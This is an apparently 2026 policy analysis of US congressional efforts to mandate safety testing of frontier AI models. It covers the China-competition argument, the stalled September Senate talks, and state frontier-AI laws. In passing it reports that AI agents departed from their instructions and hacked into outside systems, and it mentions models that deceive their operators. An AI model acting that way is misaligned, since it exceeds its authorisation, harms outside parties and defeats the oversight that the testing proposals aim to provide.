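The second point is a good argument against a broad power to block models but a weak argument for leaving things as they are, because officials already have that power and a statute could limit it. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair "statutory process". A law that only required testing, like S. 2938, would not have solved this problem. The company needed a rule about what officials could do with the evidence and how soon they had to show it.

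H.R. 9925, introduced six weeks after the withdrawal, included protections for a developer whose model is suspended. Several senators also wrote to the administration to ask about the framework, but neither effort led to a markup.

Executive action may also have delayed a law by making one less attractive to President Trump. His officials can currently choose which models to examine, keep their reasons secret and use export controls against a company that resists. H.R. 9925 would put limits on suspending a model, so Trump would give up some of that control by signing it.

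## Whether mandatory testing would cost the United States its lead over China

Members of Congress who find the existing tests inadequate may still oppose a mandate because they fear it would help China. On 15 September 2026, Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium on AI development "because then we will lose our edge to China", Roll Call reported.

Neither S. 2938 nor H.R. 9925 would stop development, but other Republicans have applied the same reasoning to regulation in general. Ted Cruz argued at a Commerce Committee hearing in May 2025 that the US should beat China by out-innovating it, not by imposing European-style rules on developers. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, called safety and speed "conflicting values" in Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*.

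The case against mandatory testing based on competition with China holds only if testing delays the release of American models, the delay lets Chinese developers catch up, and losing the lead would be worse than the dangers that testing would catch.

### The length of the delay and the size of the lead

All figures for the US lead are estimates. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the strongest Chinese models, in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own technical paper put the gap at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The article also cites estimates of roughly seven months and suggests that the gap may be widening because American companies use AI to speed up their research.

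Other estimates, however, show the gap narrowing. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, found that Chinese models trailed US models by 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3%.

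A percentage gap in test scores is hard to convert into months of lead, since the last few points can take much longer to gain than the earlier ones. The gap also varies by skill. In July, Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse than the newest frontier models at hacking, one of the abilities a mandate would test for.

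The proposed waits are short by comparison. Trump's voluntary framework allows up to 30 days, and Romney's S. 5616 allowed up to 90. In November, Amodei proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The table shows how much of the lead each wait would use up if Chinese developers faced no delay, counting a month as 30 days.

| Wait | If the lead is 3 months | If it is 7 months | If it is 8 months |
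|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 33% | 14% | 13% |
| 60 days | 67% | 29% | 25% |
| 90 days | 100% | 43% | 38% |

Only the longest wait, combined with DeepSeek's lowest estimate, would erase the whole US lead. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because companies already test their models before release and could run some of the government's tests at the same time. The government's interventions in the summer of 2026 were also brief. Anthropic's Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, and OpenAI's restricted launch of GPT-5.6 lasted 12 days.

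If testing delayed the release of every American model by 30 days, the US lead in released models would shrink by 30 days in total, not 30 days per model, provided engineers kept working on the next model while officials tested the finished one.

Amodei's wait is different because it delays the research itself. If a new model would double the speed of a company's research, a 90-day wait to use it would set the company back 45 days, since the company could have done the same work in 45 days with the model. Four such waits in two years would add up to 180 days, most of a seven-month lead. If the model sped up research by only a quarter, the company would lose 18 days per wait, or 72 days over four waits.

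Johnson's worry is therefore a strong objection to repeated pauses in research but a much weaker one to S. 5616 or S. 2938, which would have delayed a model's release while letting its developer use it internally.

### Whether Chinese developers could use the time

Chinese developers have far fewer advanced chips than US developers, which limits how fast they can train stronger models. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of China's largest AI data centers. They used satellite images of its cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could handle, then used chip sales to estimate what was inside.

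The Chinese site has an estimated capacity equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate has a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000, and even the top of that range would be only about 12% of Colossus 2. The Chinese site is projected to remain far behind until at least 2028.

Comparing two sites doesn't show how the two countries compare overall, and Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese data centers may match or slightly exceed the Chinese site in this comparison. But the gap in chip production is also large. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia.

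Johnson's supporters can reply that China came within months of the frontier despite this shortage. Bloomberg Intelligence attributes part of China's progress to efficiency, since American companies spend heavily on computing while Chinese companies manage with less. A large advantage in chips may not protect the American lead if American companies lose time.

Another explanation for China's progress is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed US official told Reuters that the US government considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar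 with the Chinese developers called it one of several factors.

The dispute over distillation matters for testing because a Chinese company can't distill a model it can't reach. If distillation is the main reason China keeps up, delaying an American model's release by a month also delays the copying, and the US lead barely shrinks. If Chinese developers mostly make their own advances, they keep progressing during the delay, and the lead shrinks by the full month. The more officials blame distillation, then, the less reason they have to fear that testing before release would erode the lead. American businesses would still lose a month's use of the model.

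Selling China better chips could help its developers much more than a month of testing US models would. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

### What the lead is worth

The last step in the argument is the hardest to test. Anthropic, which supports safety legislation, warns that if China overtook the US, authoritarian governments could shape the rules for AI and use the best models to automate repression. Anyone who takes that warning seriously has to count China overtaking the US as a large harm. But a mandate that shortened the US lead from seven months to six would not by itself put China ahead, so weighing that harm against a mandate's benefits depends on how much each lost month raises the chance of China overtaking. Johnson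 didn't estimate this.

Whether testing would cost the United States its lead also depends on what the two countries are competing for. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers wanted to put AI to use rather than build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do most of what people can (Chan, 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*). If he is right, the country that gets more hospitals and factories to adopt AI may gain more than the one whose best model is a month newer. That would weaken the case against testing a few frontier models, as long as the tests don't also slow adoption.

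An accident could also reduce the US lead. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told lawmakers that without a federal framework, an accident or misuse would lead to "really, really extreme overregulation", Fox Business reported. A serious failure might stop American development for longer than any of the proposed tests would.

John Hickenlooper, the Colorado Democrat, draws almost the opposite conclusion from Johnson's about the same race. *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (Gioino, 2026) reported that he wants American frontier AI to be the best in the world and thinks it is good that companies are moving fast, but also wants to look at safeguards. "We have regulations before an airplane can go into service," he said, also mentioning nuclear weapons. He was uncomfortable with sharing technology with China at any level.

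A country can require aircraft to be approved before use and still have a leading aircraft industry. But aviation regulators know a great deal about how planes fail, while AI researchers are still working out how to detect a model that deceives its operators. Certifying a new airliner also takes years, which would be far too slow for AI if China really is only months behind.

Supporters of testing can also argue that it would help keep American models out of Chinese hands. Developers can fix the weaknesses testers find in a model's safeguards before a foreign intelligence service discovers them, and tests can show which models need the tightest protection against theft. But testing a model doesn't secure the computers that store it. S. 2938 would have let the Energy Department demand a developer's model weights, which would have given spies another place to steal them from. The department's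 weapons laboratories do, however, have long experience of guarding secrets.

### The chip controls in the defense bill

Congress has been willing to restrict American companies to hold China back. The defense act that Trump signed in December 2025, after a 77–20 Senate vote, included the FIGHT China Act, which limited US investment in Chinese technology (Senate Banking Committee's *Scott Highlights Banking Wins in FY26 NDAA, Condemns CCP Influence*, 2025). But lawmakers dropped the GAIN AI Act's chip-sale limits from the same bill. That act, sponsored by Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, would have made companies offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

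Banks introduced another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, on 30 April 2026. He led it with Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and two other senators from each party were original sponsors, according to FDD Action (2026), which endorsed the bill. By mid-July the Senate's managers planned to add it and two related measures to the defense bill, according to a report reproduced in *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved versions of all three.

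| Measure | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of the foreign machines that make advanced chips |

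The details in the table come from *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The bills would burden companies by requiring them to track products after selling them. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that China's government called the plan a threat to global supply chains.

The White House opposed the measures too. Semafor reported that in August three conservative groups, including Heritage Action, wrote to Johnson and his deputy Steve Scalise to demand that the measures stay in the final bill. By mid-October the full House had passed its defense bill, but the Senate's version had only cleared the Armed Services Committee, as Cooper and Burke (2026) show in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*.

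Then a scandal over Nvidia's dealings in Asia turned more Republicans against the company. On 3 December Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). At a hearing that day he told Nvidia's Jensen Huang that "profit will never come before patriotism" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

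Faisal reported on 4 December that Scott had been the last lawmaker who needed to approve the measures. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them, but had not yet released the final text. Congress could still drop them, as it dropped Banks's earlier bill.

Concern about China therefore helped these restrictions advance even though the White House and, at least at first, Nvidia opposed them. The restrictions address that concern more directly than a testing mandate does, because they limit what China can buy. Banks could also present his bill as writing Trump's own January 2026 export rule into law.

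### Whether the argument changed anyone's mind

Johnson held much the same position before AI safety became a national controversy. In a March 2026 speech, he promised to "regulate only where we must" (Office of Speaker Johnson, 2026) and said the US would win the AI race if government resisted "the siren song of control" (Elkind, 2026, *Johnson says US will win AI race*). He told reporters in June that he supported a federal framework, as long as it didn't "over-regulate and stifle innovation" (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Johnson Expects National AI Framework to Be Released Thursday*).

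Members also use China to argue for different things. Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) reported that Brett Guthrie, who chairs House Energy and Commerce, cited China's high-speed railways at a hearing on broadband permits. In March, Johnson, Guthrie and other House leaders said Congress "must take action" on Trump's AI framework to beat China, according to the House Judiciary Committee (2026). Because competition with China can be used to argue for or against passing a federal AI law, it probably didn't determine what the members who cited it thought about testing.

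The White House opposed the chip bills even though Trump had warned against giving up the lead. This also suggests that officials who cite competition with China are weighing it against other goals, such as low regulation and exports. It doesn't prove they are insincere, because supporters of chip sales argue that the sales keep China dependent on American technology.

Party leaders seem to have used the China argument mostly to justify positions they already held. It may have mattered more to members without a firm view, who had little time to study testing but could easily understand the idea of a race with China. There is no good record of how many of them it persuaded.

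Sponsors could find out whether members oppose a mandate mainly because of China by proposing one that addresses that concern. The bill could limit testing to 30 days, let a developer release its model if officials missed the deadline, and suspend the waiting period if CAISI estimated that the US lead had fallen below three months. A member worried mainly about China should find that bill much easier to support, and one who still refused would probably have another reason for opposing it.

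It would also help to know whether members changed their views on testing after briefings on Chinese progress. The vote on the defense bill will be less informative, because members who dislike the chip controls can still vote for it to fund the military.

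## The Senate talks of September 2026 as a test

In September 2026, several of the usual obstacles to an AI safety law weakened at the same time. The Senate majority leader and the chair of the Commerce Committee were working on a bill with a Democrat, the public was alarmed about AI, and the heads of leading AI companies were calling for rules. The senators still didn't introduce a bill, so the episode is useful for testing the competing explanations.

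### The cancelled markup and the September alarm

Cruz had hoped to hold a markup of AI bills before the August recess. *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reported that he was considering 29 July. One candidate was Marsha Blackburn's broad package on children's safety and copyright, but Cruz would probably want the administration's approval before bringing it up. Trump met the two senators and did not endorse the package. Stan reported that Cruz later cancelled the markup, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

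It is unclear whether the committee would have considered Thune and Klobuchar's bill that day. On 30 July Klobuchar said the two would advance a bill on AI risks "immediately" after the recess, according to *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor* (Whitford, 2026).

AI agents had departed from their instructions and hacked into outside systems. Early in September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Other current and former employees of the two companies also voiced fears publicly, Solender reported, and within days several chief executives were calling for a slowdown. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings as running into "political intransigence in Washington".

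People close to the talks said the resignation was the main motive for the senators' bill (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). But Klobuchar had promised a bill weeks earlier, so the resignation more likely added urgency to an existing effort.

### The terms under discussion

Thune controlled the Senate floor and Cruz the committee, and Klobuchar could bring in Democrats. Aides told Roll Call that the senators' draft built on S. 3312, the bill Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in 2024.

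The fullest account of the terms is a Reuters report of 11 September, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). Rozen relied on Senate aides, a lobbyist involved in the talks and another person familiar with them. The bill would cover only the most capable models and place a duty of care on their developers, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. Developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, such as someone using a model to design a nuclear or biological weapon.

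The negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block the release of a model it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court, but the senators were still discussing how much power the government would have. A developer might lose weeks of sales if officials could block a model before a judge heard the case, but if officials had to persuade a judge first, a dangerous model might reach the public in the meantime.

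In return, states would lose the power to enforce their own laws on certain risks from AI models. Rozen's examples were the weapons risks, which suggests narrower preemption than in the Obernolte–Trahan draft of June. The scope would depend on the bill's list of risks. A state law requiring a company to publish a general safety plan covers weapons and much else, so a court might have to decide how much of the law the state could still enforce.

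### Whether testing would be compulsory

Klobuchar told Reuters that she wanted an agreement "requiring developers to work with government experts to verify and test models". Twelve days later, Thune described a weaker bill in an interview with Kight (2026), *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*. He said the bill would let companies opt into testing before release, while Democrats wanted to require it. The bill would also make companies report serious risks from frontier models and plan how to deal with them.

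As Thune described it, the draft was not a federal evaluation mandate. Klobuchar may have been describing what she hoped to win, or the text may have changed between the two statements.

The choice between mandatory and voluntary testing affected the whole bargain. An opt-in programme would have added little to CAISI's existing tests, although the duty of care and the power to block a model would both have been new. Voluntary testing would also have made the power to block a model harder to use, because officials need evidence of danger to defend a block in court, and a developer that expected bad results could decline the test. Refusing might look suspicious, and the duty of care would give the developer a reason to run some tests of its own, but the developer could choose which ones.

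The senators also had to settle who would do the testing, which Stan described as the main fight. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test whether models could enable serious cyberattacks or help build weapons, according to Rozen. Klobuchar's "government experts" could have worked at the laboratories or at CAISI. The laboratories knew far more about nuclear weapons, while CAISI had more experience working with AI developers.

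Roll Call reported that Cantwell was not part of the negotiations in mid-September, though she had given feedback earlier. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported on 11 September that she had made her objections on social media instead. She also wanted the Commerce Department to be able to write binding rules for AI companies, and Thune told Kight he worried this would give the executive branch too much power.

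| Issue | The draft, as reported in September | The main objection or demand |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Companies could opt in | Democrats wanted to require it |
| Who would test | Unsettled | Cantwell wanted the national laboratories |
| Detailed rules | No rulemaking power for Commerce that satisfied Cantwell | Cantwell wanted the department to write them |
| Unsafe models | The government could block some, subject to a court challenge | Negotiators had not agreed how far the power should go |
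| State laws | No enforcement on certain risks | Cantwell opposed preemption if the federal standard was weak |

The companies were divided too. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported on 14 September that OpenAI was the most supportive of the talks. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were sceptical because they thought the result might let the industry police itself.

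### How the talks stalled

Trump's "hoax" posts came at the start of the week when Gold had said the bill might appear. On 15 September John Barrasso, Thune's deputy, told reporters he did not see a solution that was "going to have a vote". Cruz said his committee was working hard on a possible markup. "The question is, do we get bipartisan agreement?" he added, according to Roll Call.

By the next day, the chance to act before the election was "essentially shut", according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask the Senate to pass a much smaller bill by unanimous consent. The bill would require a shutdown switch that the companies, not the government, would control. Kennedy said a broader AI bill would certainly be impossible before the midterms and likely in the lame-duck session as well.

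Some House Democrats asked Speaker Johnson to delay the House's recess until Congress had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). The House planned only one week in session before the election, so even a bill that passed the Senate quickly would probably have had to wait until November.

Thune had not given up. On 23 September he told Kight that the threats were real, but complained of "fear mongering". He said Klobuchar was trying to recruit more Democratic cosponsors, including Cantwell and Chris Coons of Delaware, before introducing the bill.

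Everett and Gold reported on 29 September that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz told them that without bipartisan agreement, "any markup would have to be during a lame duck". He said this frustrated him. Klobuchar agreed that the committee would not act before the election.

### Warner's request and the White House accord

Later the same day Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, forced Cruz to explain in public what he would not accept. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Warner asked the Senate to pass a new bill by unanimous consent. The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Frontier developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent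 threat to national security.

Cruz objected that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork of state laws", and cited the race with China.

Cruz's first objection was about who would hold the power. This is consistent with the draft's use of federal courts and Thune's worry about rulemaking, and suggests that a weaker role for Commerce might have mattered as much to Republicans as preemption did. Cruz also warned against legislating "in a closed manner", although he, Thune and Klobuchar had not published their own draft.

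Warner's request was a poor measure of support for safety legislation, because a senator who wanted such legislation could reasonably refuse to pass a bill that had no number and had never been through committee. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a cosponsor, seemed to accept that the request would fail. He told reporters that the Senate should take up AI in the lame-duck session unless a catastrophe forced senators to return sooner.

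While Warner was asking for binding rules, Trump and technology executives signed a voluntary joint commitment at the White House that made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. It said that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Johnson attended and praised the industry's plans for internal and external review, but did not commit to legislation.

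The signing cannot have caused the standstill, because Everett and Gold had already reported it that morning. But some senators may have been waiting for the meeting, because Johnson had announced two weeks earlier that he and Trump were summoning AI executives.

The accord did not satisfy every Republican. Thune called it "a step in the right direction" but still wanted legislation to "codify some safety protections" (Nichols, *GOP's lost week*, 2026). John Hoeven of North Dakota also thought the industry's promises needed to be backed by law. Rick Scott of Florida said the companies ultimately had to do the right thing themselves, and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin doubted that Congress would find the right solution.

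Kennedy said he trusted the AI companies "like a rest-stop bathroom", but he had proposed leaving them in control of the shutdown switch. Distrust of the companies therefore did not always lead Republicans to support government oversight.

### October to December

By about 23 October, the three senators were again close to proposing a bill, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*, which relayed a Punchbowl News report based on unnamed sources. Anthropic wanted to require public disclosure of the risks from AI systems and objected to giving the Commerce Department an "ongoing injunction power". An injunction is an order to do or stop doing something, so the department could probably have acted against a model even after its release.

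One of these demands would have made the bill stricter by requiring more disclosure, and the other would have limited officials' discretion. The two are compatible, and the forced withdrawal of Fable in June had given Anthropic a reason to be wary of the department.

Anthropic was itself on the defensive that week after a backlash against its leaked AI bill, Gold (2026) reported on 20 October in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*.

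It isn't obvious why one company's objections would stop three senators. Amodei did have access to Thune. He phoned Thune before his public warning in September and met him in Thune's office on 28 September, the night before the White House accord. Klobuchar was still looking for Democratic support, and Democrats who cared about AI safety might have hesitated to back a bill that the most safety-minded large developer opposed. Punchbowl's sources may equally have been blaming Anthropic for a disagreement among the senators.

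The election then gave Republicans a reason to settle during the lame-duck session, while they could still shape the bill, and Democrats a reason to wait. In January, Thune will lose control of the floor, Cruz will lose control of the committee, and Klobuchar will leave the Senate.

As of early December there was no public record of the three senators introducing the bill or of the committee marking it up.

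### How the explanations fared

Committee rivalry explains very little of this. The draft belonged in the Commerce Committee, whose chair was helping to write it, and the majority leader could have given it floor time. The bill also had influential sponsors, which S. 2938 had lacked.

The bill lacked enough Democratic support. Ending a filibuster would have taken seven Democratic votes if all 53 Republicans had supported the bill, or 17 with ten Republicans opposed. The filibuster seems to have affected the committee as well. Republicans had enough members there to approve a bill alone, but Cruz kept making a markup conditional on bipartisan agreement, presumably because a party-line bill would have failed on the floor.

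The calendar is a weaker excuse than Barrasso suggested. Nichols reported that Republicans kept the Senate in Washington longer than expected, and that their main achievement was a bipartisan college sports package. Senators also reached a deal on energy permitting hours before they left. Nichols listed both permitting and AI guardrails among the items the Senate might take up in the lame duck, after funding the government and passing the defense bill. Congress then passed the permitting bill. A full calendar hurts a bill most when its sponsors haven't agreed on a text, because leaders can't schedule floor time for it.

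Thune and Klobuchar kept negotiating for weeks after Trump posted his opposition. Thune had spoken to Trump privately and told Kight that he was "not really dug in" against guardrails. He thought Trump was reacting partly to "paranoia and noise". Thune had an interest in believing this, and Trump had said nothing so encouraging in public. Trump could still have influenced the draft without intervening, because a Republican who wanted his signature had good reason to keep testing voluntary and give Commerce no new rulemaking power.

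Preemption looks less decisive here than it did in the fight over the Obernolte–Trahan draft. Thune named compulsory testing and Commerce's rulemaking power, not state laws, as the Democrats' two main sticking points. But he had a reason to play down the dispute over state laws, and Cantwell's opposition to preemption depended on how strong the federal standard was. Democrats might therefore have given up more state authority in exchange for compulsory testing.

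The talks also complicate the argument about industry influence. OpenAI supported them, and the objections reported in October came from Anthropic, which favours stronger safeguards. This looks more like developers disagreeing over the form of regulation than a united industry blocking it, although such a disagreement can delay a bill just as much.

The talks lend some indirect support to the view that no mandate was needed. Johnson and several senators preferred to let the companies act first, and even Thune, who thought Congress should act, was working from a text that made testing voluntary. With the leader and the chair both involved, the senators' remaining disagreements were over whether testing should be compulsory and how much power officials should have over the results.

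Only the drafts could show how close the two sides came. A September draft would show whether testing was ever mandatory, who would have done it and which state laws the bill would have overridden. An October draft would show whether Thune and Cruz had moved toward mandatory testing before Anthropic objected. If they had, the remaining obstacle to a mandate was small by then. If testing was still voluntary, the bill would not have created a mandate even if Congress had passed it.

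## What comparisons with other laws show

Most of the suspected causes of Congress's failure to pass a mandate were present at the same time, so they are hard to tell apart by looking only at Congress. Comparisons with other laws and bills help because their supporters faced some of these obstacles but not others. The most useful comparisons are with state laws on frontier models, a federal AI law that passed in 2025, two federal privacy bills that failed, and the laws that made drug companies test their products.

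### The state laws on frontier models

When Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's frontier safety law on 6 July 2026, he complained that many federal politicians were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). California and New York had enacted similar laws in 2025, so legislatures can regulate AI developers despite industry lobbying. But none of the three laws requires an outside body to test a model.

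California's first attempt, SB 1047, came closer to an evaluation mandate. It would have made developers assess whether a model could cause mass harm before releasing it, and hire outside auditors every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. On 29 September 2025, he signed SB 53, a milder law, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). SB 53 makes developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. For each new model, they also have to summarise the risk assessments they carried out under the plan, but the state sets no standard for those assessments.

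The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists 13 changes that lawmakers made "to address opposition concerns". These changes removed a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The audits were to start only in 2030, because the committee had wanted to give a new industry of AI auditors time to grow.

New York's RAISE Act lost its audit requirement at an earlier stage. The first version would have required large developers to hire outside auditors, but an amendment removed that duty before the legislature voted, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). A report reprinted in Miller's *It's just a bill* (2026) attributes the removal to industry opposition.

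The version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) that lawmakers passed in June 2025 would have required developers to describe their test procedures in detail and keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

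New York governors can wait until the end of the year to sign a bill and can demand amendments in return for signing. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the bill's entire text with something close to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Meanwhile, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz spent more than $100,000 on digital ads and sent New Yorkers text messages warning that the bill would destroy jobs, the San Francisco Public Press (2026) reported. Andrew Gounardes, the bill's Senate sponsor, told the paper that he and his colleagues had "felt a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the negotiations.

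Legislators kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting accidents, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), but gave up the ban on unsafe releases. Hochul's own objection was that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That is a fair complaint about a rule that depended on the word "unreasonable", so lobbying may not explain every cut.

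Illinois kept an audit requirement. Starting in 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they are obeying the law and following their own safety plans. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer or charging a fee that depends on the findings. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the law, told Dougherty that a company could do everything in its plan and still release something risky.

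| State | What lawmakers dropped or delayed | Testing or audit duty in the final law | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yearly outside audits from 2030 | Publish a risk plan and summaries of the company's own assessments | $1 million |
| New York | Yearly outside audits, repeatable test records, ban on unsafe releases | Much the same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
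| Illinois | Start date, moved from 2027 to 2028 | The same, plus a yearly independent audit of compliance | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Virginia lawmakers considered a system of licensed outside assessors, but the law they enacted in 2026 only orders a study of the idea, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

State lawmakers dealt with the same companies as Congress and used much the same definition of a frontier model. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that Illinois also acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to such state laws. Unlike Congress, the three states had no filibuster, and Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office in each.

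Illinois's lack of a filibuster probably mattered less than it seems. The law passed 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House, according to the Daily Herald's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Democrats hold 78 of the 118 House seats, so at least 32 Republicans voted for it. They had little to lose, because the bill would have passed without them, but they evidently found a yearly audit tolerable.

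California and New York dropped audits from their bills even though Trump had no veto there and nobody was trading audits for federal preemption. Strict rules can therefore fail without either obstacle. Industry pressure most likely caused California's cuts, based on the state's own account of the changes.

Illinois complicates that conclusion, because OpenAI and Anthropic both supported its law. Fortune (2026) reported that in April, OpenAI had backed a different Illinois bill, which would have shielded developers from liability for some catastrophes, and that Anthropic had opposed it. OpenAI disavowed the shield in May, according to Miller. The trade group TechNet still objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Some large developers may be more willing to accept an audit of whether they keep their promises than a test that could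 delay a model's release.

New York lawmakers acknowledged in the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* that major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but found that not all gave the public consistent and sufficient information. This counts against the view that no law was needed, at least for disclosure.

The states also accommodate federal rules while keeping their own. Illinois will let a developer comply by following a federal law that requires equivalent incident reports and outside audits. New York allows a similar option, but only for incident reports. OpenAI has endorsed the matching state laws as the basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. If states keep copying each other this closely, companies will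 have less to gain from preemption and less reason to accept federal testing in exchange for it.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. Websites have 48 hours to remove such images after a victim asks. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in February 2025 and the House passed it 409–2 in April, with two Republicans opposed, according to CBS News' *House passes "Take it Down Act"*. Trump signed it on 19 May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025).

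The bill had already failed once, in the 118th Congress, when it passed the Senate unanimously but never got a House vote, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Applauds Presidential Signing of the TAKE IT DOWN Act*. Deseret News (2025) attributes the lack of a vote to the House's Republican leaders. Supporters then tried to add the bill to a spending deal in December 2024, but the deal collapsed after Trump and Elon Musk urged members to reject it (Chow, 2025, *Inside the First Major U.S. Bill Tackling AI Harms—and Deepfake Abuse*).

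The next Congress passed the bill in four months. By then Ted Cruz, who had written it, chaired the Commerce Committee, and Melania Trump was campaigning for it. A spokesperson for Cruz told Chow that winning floor time is the biggest challenge for bills like this one, and that Melania Trump's support had been crucial in the House. This is good evidence that the White House can speed up an AI bill, but weaker evidence that its opposition can kill one, since nothing suggests that Biden opposed the bill in 2024.

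The bill also had identifiable victims, which sponsors of frontier testing lacked. In October 2023, classmates of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, and Francesca Mani, a 15-year-old in New Jersey, used AI to make fake nude pictures of them. Berry's mother contacted Cruz's office, which drafted the bill, and both girls spent hours talking to congressional staff. Members could see who had been hurt and what a website should do about it.

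More than 120 organisations supported the act, including police groups and victims' charities, as did Meta and Snapchat. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode told Chow that companies were comfortable partly because the bill did not change Section 230, the law that protects websites from being sued over what their users post. Removing reported images also requires only some staff time and software from a platform.

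Industry support for the act fits the claim that companies can block bills they dislike, but it doesn't prove it. Sympathetic victims and the First Lady supported the act, so companies might have lost if they had fought it.

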